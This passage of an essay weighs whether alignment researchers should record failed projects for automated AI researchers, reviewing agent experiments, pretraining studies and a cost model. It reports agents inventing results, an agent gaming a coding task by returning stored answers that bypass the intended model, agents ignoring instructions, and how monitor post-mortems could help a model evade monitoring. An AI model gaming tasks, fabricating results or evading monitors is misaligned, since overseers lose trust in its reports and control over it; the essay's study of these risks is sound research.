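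Next, agents tried to reproduce experiments from 15 of the papers, with ten tasks per paper. They met 64.4% of the requirements when working from the record and 57.4% when working from the paper and code. These scores count hard tasks three times as much as easy ones. The record's advantage was 4.9 percentage points on easy tasks and 8.5 on hard ones.

One of the largest gains was on a reinforcement learning paper whose published code needed over 30 gigabytes of graphics memory. The agent with the record rewrote the method in a different programming framework, which needed less than 2 gigabytes, and trained 17 models. The other agent struggled with the original code and attempted training only three times before its budget ran out. An agent with a record still invented results on one other paper, while agents without records did so on two.

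The advantage may be smaller than the reported 7 points. The scores that Liu and colleagues list for the 15 papers average about 61.6% and 56.0%, a gap of 5.6 points. Each paper had only one run of each kind. The experts' checklists were also the marking scheme, so an agent whose record drew on them had indirect help with what the judge would look for. A researcher writing up her own work would not know how anyone would grade its reproduction.

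### Records of failure on open-ended tasks

In the experiment closest to an automated researcher's job, agents had to improve on existing solutions to five RE-Bench tasks, rather than reproduce a paper whose method had already worked. Liu and colleagues compared two agents. Both started with the official solution, its code and an explanation of how it works, but one also had a record of what earlier AI agents had tried and how it had gone. The researchers removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the official solution, so that the agent could not copy a winning answer. Each agent had eight hours and $50 of model use.

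One task is to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program receives 100 million whole numbers and keeps a running total, adding a number only if an odd number of positive numbers came before it. For the list 3, −2, 5, 4, it skips the 3, adds the −2 and the 5, and skips the 4, so the totals are 0, −2, 3 and 3. The score is the logarithm of the running time in milliseconds, so lower is better. Going through the numbers one by one would be slow, so the official solution splits them into blocks and passes over the data three times.

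The two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, went about the task as follows:

1. The agent with the record read about earlier attempts and found a design in which each block can start work before the blocks ahead of it have finished. It had a working version after 11 minutes, with a score of 0.47.
2. The other agent reasoned from scratch and got its first score, 0.38, after 37 minutes. By then the agent with the record had improved further and was still ahead.
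3. At about 48 minutes, the agent without the record noticed that every number in the test lay between −10 and 9. Such numbers fit in 8 bits of memory instead of the usual 32, and using 8 bits, together with a change to how the program handled each block, cut the data it had to move to about a quarter.
4. The agent with the record had briefly considered the same idea, but never tried it. It went on correcting errors in the recommended design, and took the best score in the record as a sign of how far anyone could get.
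5. The agent without the record took the lead after about 75 minutes and finished ahead.

On all five tasks, the agent with the record made a useful first move sooner, but it finished ahead on only three.

| Task | Better score | Finished ahead | What the agent with the record did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the running-total program | Lower | Agent without the record | Kept to a recorded design |
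| Train a language model without several standard operations | Lower | Agent without the record | Tried many recorded designs, none of which helped |
| Repair a model after somebody has scrambled its table of words | Lower | Agent with the record | Avoided a recorded dead end |
| Train a chatbot by reinforcement learning | Higher | Agent with the record | Refined the official method instead of replacing it |
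| Get an older model to solve programming problems | Higher | Agent with the record | Wrote many of the answers itself |

The repair task shows most clearly how a record of failure can save time. The rows in a table of words were in the wrong order, and one obvious approach was to work out the original order. The record included a warning that such shortcuts had failed, and the agent that read it never tried to recover the order. The other agent tried after 19 minutes and gave up when it saw that the attempt had failed. Five and a half hours later it tried again, apparently because it had forgotten the result. Agents that work for many hours may therefore need records of their own failures as much as records of other people's.

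The largest gain, on the programming task, is also the most doubtful. Agents had to build a system that gets GPT-3.5, a much older model, to solve 165 problems. The record included an attempt by an earlier agent that had stored its own answers to problems it recognised and returned those instead. That attempt had scored below the official solution, so it passed the filter, and the approach was recommended in the record as promising. The agent that read this started building a library of answers within an hour and had solved 78 problems after four and a half hours, compared with 21 for the official solution. The other agent spent more than six hours on better prompts before it had the same idea, and finished with 68. The record saved hours, but the method bypassed the model the system was meant to use, so neither agent's work shows much about how to get better results from GPT-3.5.

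### Why a weaker model gained more

Liu and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to repeat the two tasks on which the agent with the record had done worse, and the results reversed. Lower scores are better on both tasks. On the running-total program, the agent with the record reached 0.27, while the agent without it stayed at about 0.64, where it had started. On the language model with restricted operations, the older model scored 0.73 with the record and 1.03 without it, whereas the newer model had scored 1.02 with the record and 0.69 without it.

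Both models got the same advice from the record on the restricted language model task. Sonnet 4.5 chose one recommended design, kept the others in reserve, and spent about seven hours improving it. Sonnet 4.6 built all the alternatives because it could, and divided its time among designs that turned out to be no better. As a result, it did worse with the record than the older Sonnet 4.5 did. The agent without the record committed to a single design within half an hour and improved it for the rest of the run.

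Liu and colleagues conclude that a record's value seems to depend on how much it contains that the agent could not discover for itself. Automated researchers will probably be more capable than the people or models whose failures they read about, and a more capable researcher learns less from a failure caused by limited skill than from one caused by the problem itself. This is another reason for the theorist to note how hard she tried. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest labeling each entry in an AI record with the kind of model that made the attempt, so that later agents can judge how seriously to take it.

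They also use a larger collection of agent runs, 24,008 by 21 models on 228 tasks, to argue that losing the records of failed runs is expensive. Runs that fell short of a task's reference score made up 31.6% of runs but 90.2% of the $63,483 spent. A shared record would save much less than 90%, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which probably cost more to attempt whether or not they succeed, and because some failed runs try something new. The clearest waste is the 14.4% of all tokens used by runs that worked out solutions other agents had already found.

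The five-task experiment is narrow in scope. Liu and colleagues ran each agent once per task and model, so luck could explain some of the results. The failures came from AI agents, and another AI system turned their logs into advice. None of the tasks was an alignment problem, and all of them had automatic scores, so an agent could find out within minutes or hours whether the advice was good.

These limits could make the record look more or less useful than it would be in alignment research. Without a score, an agent cannot easily tell that an approach has failed, so it needs other people's experience more. But it also has more trouble telling when that experience is misleading.

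### How agents use what they are given

How a record presents its advice may matter as much as the advice itself. While building their automated researchers, Wen and colleagues tried giving them a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a quick check, training in full, analysing the results and repeating. The agents did worse with the workflow than with none. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow led the agent through planning and into a full experiment, whereas agents that could choose their own steps tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment. Wen and colleagues saw this pattern across many development runs but did not confirm it at full scale.

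A procedure is easy to follow, but a researcher who writes up her experience as one may leave out part of her skill, which is knowing when to depart from it. For example, "Run the quick check before the full training" is good advice for most projects. An agent can apply it more sensibly if it knows what the check is for, which the record can explain by adding that the check once saved her a week by exposing a faulty assumption.

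Agents also benefit from reading one another's findings while they work. In the work on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues, five agents shared a forum. When the researchers removed the forum, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Each agent also relied on its own notes. Every attempt began as a fresh session, so an agent knew what it had tried before only from a file where it had recorded its earlier methods and scores.

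How agents access the findings also matters. Wen and colleagues compared a database that agents could search by keyword, a search service run by another agent, and a full copy of the findings in each agent's own workspace. The full copy worked best. Agents could browse it and come across useful findings they hadn't thought to search for. Newcomers to Collins's laser laboratories likewise did not know which questions to ask. Researchers may therefore help an agent more by leaving their notes in a few plain files it can read through than by building an elaborate database.

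A clear record doesn't help if the agent ignores it. The agents that Trehan and Chopra tested often reverted to what they had learned in training. They kept using an outdated command for a cloud computing service although their instructions included the current documentation, and when something went wrong they tended to blame the newer software and return to the old version. In another project, the instructions called for a complicated planning method, but training was slow and the agent switched to a simpler, more familiar one. These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But the knowledge most worth recording often goes against common practice, and models with this tendency would be most likely to override it.

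### No test yet with alignment researchers' own records

None of these experiments gave agents an alignment researcher's own account of her failed attempts or her reasons for choosing her agenda, and no published test appears to have done so. The closest is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which 30 written ideas from safety researchers did not improve the agents' results. But those ideas proposed new methods and did not describe what the researchers had already tried, and the agents could measure their progress on every problem. The preferences in *TASTE* also came from safety researchers, but they concerned proposals written by a model, which the raters had not previously worked on.

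There will soon be more material for such a test. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every negative result by default, and expect the logs to be useful for training later agents and as a searchable record of failures. These logs will include what AI agents tried on problems that somebody had already specified, but not what people learned in earlier years or why anyone thought those problems were worth specifying.

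A proper test would give two groups of agents the same open question and published literature, and give one group the researcher's notes as well. Other researchers would then judge the results without knowing which group had produced them. This would be expensive because it would take many runs. If the results produced with the notes were judged better in 60% of comparisons, an experiment would need about 200 independent comparisons, or 400 runs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $3,000 of model credits that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each of their open-ended questions, the runs would cost about $1.2 million, not including the judges' pay.

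A quicker design could be based on Anthropic's next-step test. Somebody could take a dated log such as Thomas Kwa's, stop at a point where the project was about to go wrong, and ask a model what it would do next. In Kwa's work on the Go network, the right answer would have been to look at the moves on a board. One group of models would see only the log of that project, and another would also see the lessons he had drawn from earlier ones. Each comparison would take minutes, and a few researchers who kept honest records could supply enough cases to show whether the lessons help. The cases would have to include points where the researcher had made good choices, or models could score well simply by disagreeing with him.

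## What writing up costs, and what can go wrong with it

An alignment researcher who wants to leave a record of her work can write a full paper, a short post-mortem on a project she dropped, or a running log. A paper takes weeks and a log takes minutes a day. There are many measurements of how long papers take, but few for post-mortems or logs.

### Hours for a paper, a post-mortem and a log

The most detailed figures on how long a paper takes come from surgery. Ponterotto (2019), in *Monetary Equivalent Value (MEV) of a Published Article in Psychology*, cites a 2013 study in which 13 surgeons reported the time spent on 171 of their published studies. The median was 177 hours for the whole team, with a range from 29 to 1,287. Preparing the manuscript took 39 hours, submitting it 10, and the work after submission 17, so turning a finished analysis into a published paper took 66 hours, more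 than a third of the total. Some of the papers were over 20 years old, so the surgeons were probably estimating from memory.

Surveys in other fields give lower and less consistent numbers. In *The State of Authorship* (2016), Grigston and Mudrak surveyed 132 researchers and found a median of 2.1 days for preparing a manuscript before its first submission. In *Scientific sinkhole* (2019), LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues surveyed 372 researchers and found a median of 14 hours for formatting alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since 2.1 eight-hour days is about 17 hours, which would leave three hours for the writing. Much of the formatting may happen after a rejection, or people may misjudge how long they spend.

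Nobody appears to have timed short post-mortems. A page or two on what the researcher tried, what happened and why she stopped might take from an hour to a day, depending mostly on how easily she can find the old results. If each takes four hours, she could write 16 in the time the surgeons needed to publish one finished analysis.

Writing up a whole agenda and the reasons behind it is more like writing a grant proposal. *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It* describes its author's shock at finding, after starting to track the hours, that each proposal took 80 to 100. The research plan was only a fraction of that work, so 40 hours may be closer for an agenda. The author's surprise is a reason to be suspicious of any unmeasured figure, including these guesses of four and 40 hours.

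Keeping a log for ten minutes a day takes about 38 hours over 225 working days, or 2% of an 1,800-hour year. *A pocket guide to electronic laboratory notebooks in the academic life sciences* explains that everyone doing active research in those fields already has to keep a notebook, and that codes of conduct usually require laboratories to store it for at least ten years.

The simplest way to make writing up take less time and effort is to give up polish. A researcher writing for AI readers can skip formatting and submission, and let a model turn her rough notes into readable prose. She can also avoid writing altogether if a machine records the work while she does it.

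### Recording the work as it happens

A 2023 forum post proposed that alignment researchers record their working process so that developers could later train models on it. A ten-page paper can take years of thought, and a model trained only on the paper learns little about how to do that thinking.

| What to record | What a model could learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Version histories of documents | Which change an author makes next, and how she responds to comments | Almost none |
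| Screens and keystrokes | How she moves between code, papers and notes | Some people would find it intrusive or distracting |
| Meetings | How researchers question and correct one another | Everyone present has to consent |
| Spoken commentary | Why she takes each step | Extra time for every hour she narrates |

Version histories have the advantage of covering documents that researchers wrote years ago. Commentary takes the most time. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who had filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10% to 20% longer. At one hour a week for 45 weeks, that would add 4.5 to 9 hours a year. The proposal recommended commentary only occasionally, if at all.

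Its author acknowledged that a central store of private conversations would attract hackers, and that someone could prompt a model trained on it to reveal unpublished work or to imitate a researcher well enough to find out how best to persuade him. Constant recording might also put people off joining the field. The author suggested making recording voluntary and letting researchers store their own data and decide when, and on what terms, to release it.

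The author hoped to use the data to train models that imitate researchers, because such models seemed less likely to game a reward, and conceded that reinforcement learning would need far less of it. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which also weakens the case for recording everything. Models can now read a record at the start of a project without being trained on it, but raw recordings are a poor format for this, and someone has to extract the decisions and dead ends from them. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which records of failure became useful only after someone had annotated them with the underlying cause.

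### A log that the coding agent keeps

The Live Research Manager, which Liu and colleagues built for this purpose, works from a researcher's conversations with a coding agent. It is a set of plain-language instructions that the agent loads, and it has six steps:

1. **During the session,** it does nothing that the researcher would notice.
2. **When the session ends,** the agent goes back over the conversation, the experimental results and the changes to the code. It picks out what it did itself and what the researcher proposed or confirmed.
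3. **It sorts each event** into one of seven types: decision, experiment, dead end, change of direction, claim, practical trick, or observation that does not fit elsewhere. A decision comes with the alternatives and the evidence.
4. **It labels the origin of each entry.** The idea may be the researcher's own, a suggestion from the AI, something the AI carried out, or an AI suggestion that she revised. A suggestion keeps its label until she explicitly confirms it.
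5. **It holds back unsettled observations.** An observation becomes a formal entry once she agrees with it in words, comments on the result of a relevant experiment, or builds something on it. It also counts as settled if she moves to another topic and does not return to it within five turns of the conversation.
6. **At the next session,** the agent reads its summary of the earlier ones and brings up whatever bears on the task. If two entries contradict each other, it keeps both and asks her to decide.

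Liu and colleagues kept a log of their own paper in this way, covering 38 sessions between 12 March and 26 April 2026. One dead end in the log was an attempt to fix a version of their research records that had become worse at helping agents answer questions about failed attempts. They thought the records contained too much code, and that trimming it would bring accuracy back to about 80%. They cut the code by roughly two thirds, but accuracy stayed at 57.5%. They concluded that even 200 or so lines of additional text could make the information about failures hard to find. This is useful to anyone designing such a record, but most papers would have left it out.

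They say the manager adds no documentation work. This is plausible for the capture itself, but they did not time any researchers or check how much of a project the log missed. At the end of the six weeks, 94 observations were still waiting for promotion, and someone may have to look through them.

The log also contains only what reached the machine. Suppose a researcher realises on a walk that her lie detector is really responding to the length of the answers. The next morning she types "let's drop the detector and go back to the other dataset". The agent can record the change of direction, but not her reason for it. If it fills in a plausible reason, the log becomes worse than if it had left the reason blank. The log misses whiteboard conversations with colleagues too, and reasons she would rather not type, such as having lost faith in a collaborator's results.

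The rule about changing topic could also lead to entries that present an interruption as a conclusion, because she might leave a question for five turns when a deadline comes up, even if she hasn't answered it. Spending two minutes at the end of each day saying why she dropped or chose something would fix much of this, and would take seven and a half hours a year.

### What cheap logging leaves undone

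When work is still under way, researchers barely have to choose between new research and writing up, because logging takes little effort. A researcher who works with a coding agent can keep a usable record of her experiments while she runs them, and she has little reason not to, apart from privacy.

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the manager can't record earlier work because it needs an agent present throughout a project. They have a separate program that builds records from old papers, code and logs, but it can't recover what those sources omit. Document histories, emails and chat messages would give it more material. Even so, someone who chose her agenda in 2021 after a few long conversations may have no written trace of the argument that convinced her. A theorist who thinks mostly on paper has the same problem even with last month's work.

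She can still make the job quicker. She could have a model read her old files, list the projects that stop without explanation, and write questions about each one. Answering aloud at 150 words a minute, she could give a 3,000-word answer in 20 minutes.

Suppose a researcher has dropped 20 projects and has one agenda to explain. At four hours a project and 40 for the agenda, writing all of it up would take 120 hours, or about 3% of the 3,600 she has in two years. A spoken version might take half as long. Either way, the choice between writing up and new research affects only a few weeks of her time, provided she aims for usable notes rather than papers.

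### Tidied stories

These retrospective records rely on memory, and people remember their reasoning as better than it was. In 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

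Medawar's complaint about the scientific paper applies equally to a researcher's post-mortem of a failed project. If Thomas Kwa had written up his Go project from memory years later, he might have reported only that he inspected the moves and found the flaw. That account would be accurate, but a reader would not learn how long a careful person can go without checking when the score is good.

AI systems that reconstruct a project can also tidy its history. Liu and colleagues instruct the program they use for old papers never to invent claims or results, but they also require it to produce a history with at least eight entries, including at least one dead end. Many papers mention no dead ends, so the program has to make one from other material in the paper, such as a comparison in which one version of the method did worse. A comparison that the researchers planned from the start could then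 look like a path they tried and abandoned.

The best protection is to separate what the researcher knew at the time from what she thinks now. She can quote an old message with its date, and write "I can't remember why" when she can't. Records made at the time deserve more trust than later ones, so readers also need to know which kind each entry is.

### Failures without causes

An accurate record of a failure can still mislead, because an idea may fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. How far a failure should lower a reader's confidence in the idea depends on how much more often unsound ideas fail the same test than sound ones do.

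| What the record shows | Chance that a sound idea would fail | Chance that the idea is sound, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A thorough test with many settings | 5% | 1% |
| Only that it failed | 50% | 12% |
| A bug that would have ruined any experiment | 100% | 20% |

In the last case, the failure carries no information because the test would have failed whether or not the idea was sound, so the idea is as promising as it was before. The 50% in the middle row is a guess about how often first attempts fail for incidental reasons. A reader who rules out an idea after seeing "tried it, didn't work" is assuming the test was thorough.

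One such reader does limited damage, but automated research could increase it, because thousands of agents might consult the same entry. Liu and colleagues also built an automatic auditor that checks records for flaws. If a record marks an approach as a dead end but also contains a claim in its favour, the auditor flags a critical error. They planted one such contradiction in each of 23 records, and the auditor caught all of them. This check is useful if the dead-end entry is right. But if someone gave up on an approach because of a bug, and a later team revived it while extending the record, the auditor could flag their good work until they corrected the old entry.

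Often the researcher doesn't know why an attempt failed. She can still say how little she tried, such as one setting on one model before a deadline, so that a later agent knows a small second attempt may be worth making. This also reduces the risk, seen in the experiments on RE-Bench, that a record leads a capable agent to try fewer approaches.

### Records as training data

Developers may train their next models on anything a researcher publishes online. Some people worry that writing about misaligned AI teaches models to behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

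One version of the model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove about 9% of the main training data, including most discussion of AI and science fiction about hostile robots. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news stories, research papers and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems choosing a misaligned action for one version and an aligned action for the other.

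The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the 2,671 situations that came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, but not the 1,503 that came from a textbook.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
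|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned examples had a small effect, which did not carry over to the textbook questions or last through later training. After the researchers had trained all the models to be helpful and safe, the model given misaligned examples throughout its initial training made fewer misaligned choices than the one given only ordinary text. Adding misaligned examples only near the end of initial training did produce lasting increases in misaligned choices. The aligned examples had a large effect, much of which persisted.

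These results give a researcher little reason to keep a post-mortem private. The misaligned examples totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, with thousands of documents for each article question. A thousand post-mortems of 2,000 words would total about 2.7 million tokens, roughly 1/2,000 as much, and few would tell stories about an AI system seizing power. The improvement from filtering is larger, but the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing safety research. Each version was also trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

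OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) weakens the worry further. Its researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, and trained copies on 230,000 of the aligned or misaligned documents. They then trained the copies to reason, without any safety training. The copies still differed in the expected direction on the original questions, but by less. They showed no consistent difference on more realistic tests of chat and agents, and on one benchmark the copy trained on the misaligned documents behaved better. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they cover only one way of adding the documents.

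If developers remain concerned, they can add good examples, which worked much better in the small models than removing bad ones. Filtering out everything about deception and reward hacking would also leave a model badly prepared to do alignment research.

### Which records to restrict

A stronger reason for restricting some records is that they contain information a misaligned model could use. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed writing on how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect when it is being monitored. A post-mortem on a monitor might list every trick that got past it. The next person building a monitor needs that list, but a model could use it to evade the new monitor.

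Researchers can deal with this by keeping such records out of training data while letting chosen agents read them. They could keep the post-mortem in a private store that is open to the team improving the monitor but closed to the agents it monitors. Some researchers instead publish a document with a unique string in it, so that developers can filter out the document before training. That works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't stop an agent from finding the page online.

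Restricting access to a record also has drawbacks. People who don't know it exists can't ask for it, and a private folder may become inaccessible when its owner changes jobs. A public note giving the record's subject and a person to contact would solve most of this without revealing the contents. But the tools for restricting access are not ready. Liu and colleagues have not yet built detailed access controls for the part of their format that holds decisions and dead ends, which is the part most likely to need them.

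Some records would also help people trying to make AI more powerful. Advice on keeping a large training run stable is useful to anyone who trains models, whereas a guide to a specialised interpretability package mostly helps safety researchers. The guide is also more needed, because coding agents already know popular software well and make larger mistakes with specialised software. Researchers generally share more sensitive material with a few trusted colleagues or leave out the details that matter most. Deciding entry by entry what to share avoids the problem on Kwa's team at MIRI, where uncertainty about a few sensitive ideas discouraged people from sharing anything.

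## How the best split depends on the time left

Earlier automation of alignment research favours writing up past work only if it would reduce the value of a researcher's new results more than the value of her written record. Someone who expects AI to take over the field in two years may decide to record what nobody else knows, because agents will soon surpass any new results she produces. But automation can also make her record less useful, since a note that a method fails saves little time once an agent can test the method in an afternoon.

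### A model of the choice

A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate the comparison. Its discount factor, d, is the share of value that survives automation. Suppose d is 0.82 if the handover is distant, because people get most of the benefit before then, and 0.28 if it is near.

Some of the value may escape this discount. For example, work on a safeguard that a company needs for its first automated researchers keeps its full value. Let e be the share of an hour's research that escapes. The hour is then worth

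e + (1 − e)d

where 1 is the value it would have if automation never came. On the same scale, let S be the value of a complete record of everything the researcher knows, and α the share of that value that escapes. The record is worth

S[α + (1 − α)d]

She will probably write the most useful notes first, so each further hour adds less. After w hours she has captured a share 1 − exp(−w/τ) of the record's value, where τ, in hours, sets how quickly the returns fall. If τ is 50, she captures half the value in 35 hours. In 120 hours, roughly enough for notes on 20 dropped projects and an account of one agenda, she captures 91%.

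One more hour of writing adds

(S/τ)[α + (1 − α)d] exp(−w/τ)

She should stop when this falls to the value of an hour of research. Setting the two equal and solving for w gives the best number of hours:

w* = τ ln(S[α + (1 − α)d] / (τ[e + (1 − e)d]))

If the result is negative, she should not write anything.

Suppose S is 100 and τ is 50. Then the first hour of writing is worth about two hours of research before any discount.

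| Share of the record's value that escapes (α) | Share of the research's value that escapes (e) | Best hours of writing, distant date | Best hours of writing, near date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 76 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 12 |

The date of automation affects the best split only if α and e differ, because when they are equal, automation reduces the value of the record and the research in the same proportion. A nearer date calls for more writing if α is larger than e, and less if α is smaller.

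If agents will soon be able to run a researcher's experiments, but she knows a good deal that they could not work out, she should nearly double the time she spends writing as the date approaches. The last row applies to someone building a monitor for the first automated researchers. Half the value of her record is not discounted, but neither is any of the value of her research, so a nearer date is a reason for her to write less.

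Even if the best number of hours to spend writing up stays the same, those hours are a larger share of her time when less time is left. Thirty-five hours is 1% of two working years but 0.2% of ten. This may be part of why short timelines seem to favour writing up.

In this model, a wrong guess about the date or the discounts does only modest harm. If the best amount is 76 hours and she writes for 35, she loses the equivalent of 23 hours of her research. If the best amount is zero and she writes for 35, she loses about 13 hours. S matters more. Each doubling of S adds 35 hours whatever the date, so if her record were worth 1,000 hours of research instead of 100, she should write for about 150 hours even with α and e at zero. Before worrying about timelines, she could usefully estimate how much she knows that nobody has written down.

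### Which parts of a record escape the discount

A list of dead ends may save only cheap automated hours. Suppose her notes on 20 failed methods would save later agents 1,000 hours. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for a model, the notes would save $4,000. They would save $150,000 if human researchers did the work at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The α of such a list is close to zero.

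Most of the discount could be avoided by a record that changes what agents aim for. Suppose a theorist's condition for giving up stops an automated team from spending its best year on a rule that cannot work. The benefit depends on how much better the team's next direction is, and cheaper agent hours do not reduce that benefit. Faster agents might even increase it, since without the record they would get further in the wrong direction. The model would then understate the record's value because it caps α at 1.

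Records of judgement have a high α only while AI systems lack judgement. Africa expected senior researchers who can set directions to become much more valuable as research gets easier to carry out, but his 18-month forecast runs only to September 2027. After that, these records might be worth much less.

Scott Alexander raises a similar doubt in *Writing For The AIs*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Chatbots sometimes refer him to his own posts when he asks about a topic, and he would be pleased if they sent the next thousand people there. He calls such writing "good work with a time limit". For now AI systems need him to review the evidence and summarize it well, but he expects them to do this as well without him in a few years.

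This seems right for reviews of published evidence, because an AI system can read the same studies. If an alignment researcher spends her last two years before the handover writing a careful survey of other people's papers, the survey has an α near zero. The same isn't true of her unpublished failures and reasons, which no later system can find in the literature.

Alexander is also sceptical about writing arguments in the hope that AI systems will come to believe them. One essay would barely affect a system that averages over everything in its training data, and a superintelligence that thinks the question through for itself would soon get far beyond anything the essay could add. For an essay to matter, the AI would have to fall somewhere between these two cases, and he doesn't see what theory of AI motivation would lead to that.

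The worry about averaging matters less for a research record, because an agent can read it at the start of a project rather than only in training, as one document among billions. The worry about superior reasoning still applies, but more to arguments than to facts. A brilliant system could refute the researcher's case against a rival approach without reading it, but could not deduce that she tried the approach for a month on a single small model, or that a colleague talked her out of it. If she expects very capable readers, she should put what happened first and her arguments second. The first automated researchers may need the arguments too, since current models are poor at predicting which proposals experienced researchers prefer.

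### What the model leaves out

The model measures everything in hours, but some failures are expensive because of the computing power they use. A note that prevents somebody from repeating a failed $500,000 training run would save that money no matter how cheap agents' labour becomes.

Limited computing power also slows automated research itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. Progress on algorithms then speeds up only by the square root of the speedup in labour, so if researchers work nine times as fast, progress is three times as fast. Cotra was writing about research that makes models more capable, but the same reasoning applies to alignment work that needs many experiments. If tenfold labour makes such work only 3.2 times as fast, the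 near-date d rises from 0.28 to about 0.45. In the table row where the best amount was 76 hours, it falls to just under 60.

The researcher also doesn't know the date, so she should average the values of research and writing across the dates she considers possible before choosing her hours. With α = 0.5 and e = 0, equal chances of a near and a distant date give 52 hours of writing. This is below 58, the midpoint between 40 hours for the distant date and 76 for the near one, because an hour of research is worth more if the date is distant, which gives that possibility more weight in the average.

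Human readers benefit too, especially if the date is distant. A newcomer who reads the record in 2029 and works for six more years gets far more out of it than one who has six months left, and there may be many more newcomers by then. S is therefore larger for a distant date. If S doubled, the best amount of writing would rise from 40 hours to about 75, almost the same as for a near date. The benefit to human readers could therefore cancel most of the effect of timelines in the case where that effect seemed largest.

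In the model, an hour of writing is equally productive whenever the researcher does it, but if she waits, she may forget her reasons or leave the field. This matters less if someone could still get the same information from her later.

### Could AI researchers ask people later?

Automated researchers could ask people for information when they need it, instead of relying on notes written in advance. A researcher who writes now has to guess which of her failures will matter, and most of her notes may never help anyone. An agent about to try something would know what to ask, and could follow up when an answer was unclear. Its questions would also help draw out knowledge that an expert omits because she doesn't realise anyone lacks it.

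Scientists already ask one another for unpublished material and often fail to get it. Vines, Albert and colleagues (2013), in *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, asked for the data behind 516 biology papers between 2 and 22 years old. They searched for the authors' current addresses, sent a reminder after three weeks, and waited about seven weeks in all. They received 101 datasets.

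No author address worked for a quarter of the papers. Half of the authors whose address seemed to work did not reply, regardless of the paper's age. Among those who reported on their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% for each year since publication. Some datasets had been on a stolen computer, and others were perhaps in a parent's attic or on a floppy disk the author could no longer read.

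A more recent study, *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024), looked at 84 publications whose authors had promised data on request. Requests produced the data for about 20% of them. About half of the corresponding authors never answered, and about 8% had addresses that no longer worked.

Few records would be lost in two years. If 90% of a set of records exist today and the odds that each still exists fall by 17% a year, 86% would remain after two years and 58% after ten. Vines and colleagues found that the data from the most recent papers still existed in every case where the authors reported its status. Getting a reply is therefore the more serious problem on a short timeline. Alignment researchers would probably reply more often than biologists asked for old measurements, because they would have a much better reason to help. Vines and colleagues thought their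 own reason for asking, a study of reproducibility, was not especially compelling.

But unlike a dataset on a disk, a researcher's memory of why she dropped an approach can fade or become oversimplified before anyone asks about it.

Human attention would also be scarce. If 1,000 automated teams each had one ten-minute question a week for the same theorist, answering them all would take her 167 hours a week. She could answer about 240 in a 40-hour week spent on nothing else. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* cites the shortage of people as a reason to automate alignment research, since the field may need a lot of labour quickly and "humans are slow". The same people would also have to check the agents' results and decide what to trust. A written record would let agents answer routine questions themselves, leaving the theorist more time for questions it doesn't cover.

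Delays would also set research back more. If a team works ten times as fast as people do, it loses as much progress by waiting three days for an answer as a person makes in a month, unless it has something else to work on.

The time for asking researchers about their past work may be short. Cotra estimates that AI may already be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though she calls the figure very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. There might then be only months in which automated researchers were good enough to use people's answers but still needed them. To do much of the answering before those months begin, a researcher would have to write something down.

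The objection is strongest for details that an agent is unlikely to need and that the researcher could easily look up, such as the exact settings of an old experiment. She can leave those in a folder and say where it is. The objection is weaker for her reasons, which may exist only in her memory.

### Waiting for cheaper writing

She might instead put off writing until AI interviewers can get the information out of her more quickly. Such interviewers already exist. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis et al., 2026) describes a system that always asks the questions in a researcher's guide and also makes up its own follow-ups. It checks whether the person has already answered a question, declined to answer, or answered enough follow-ups. A guide for dropped projects could include the question of why the researcher stopped, and the system could follow up if the answer was vague.

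In a pilot, the system's developers randomly assigned 40 students to a human interviewer or the system, which ran on a small, old language model. The interviews covered how students look for help with their studies. Individual answers were 38% longer with the human interviewers, but the AI interviews produced more text in total because the system asked its questions much faster. The answers were equally relevant, averaging 4.9 out of 5, and the human interviews scored slightly higher for specific detail, at 3.8 against 3.5. The differences in answer length and detail could both have been chance, but with only 40 students, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference.

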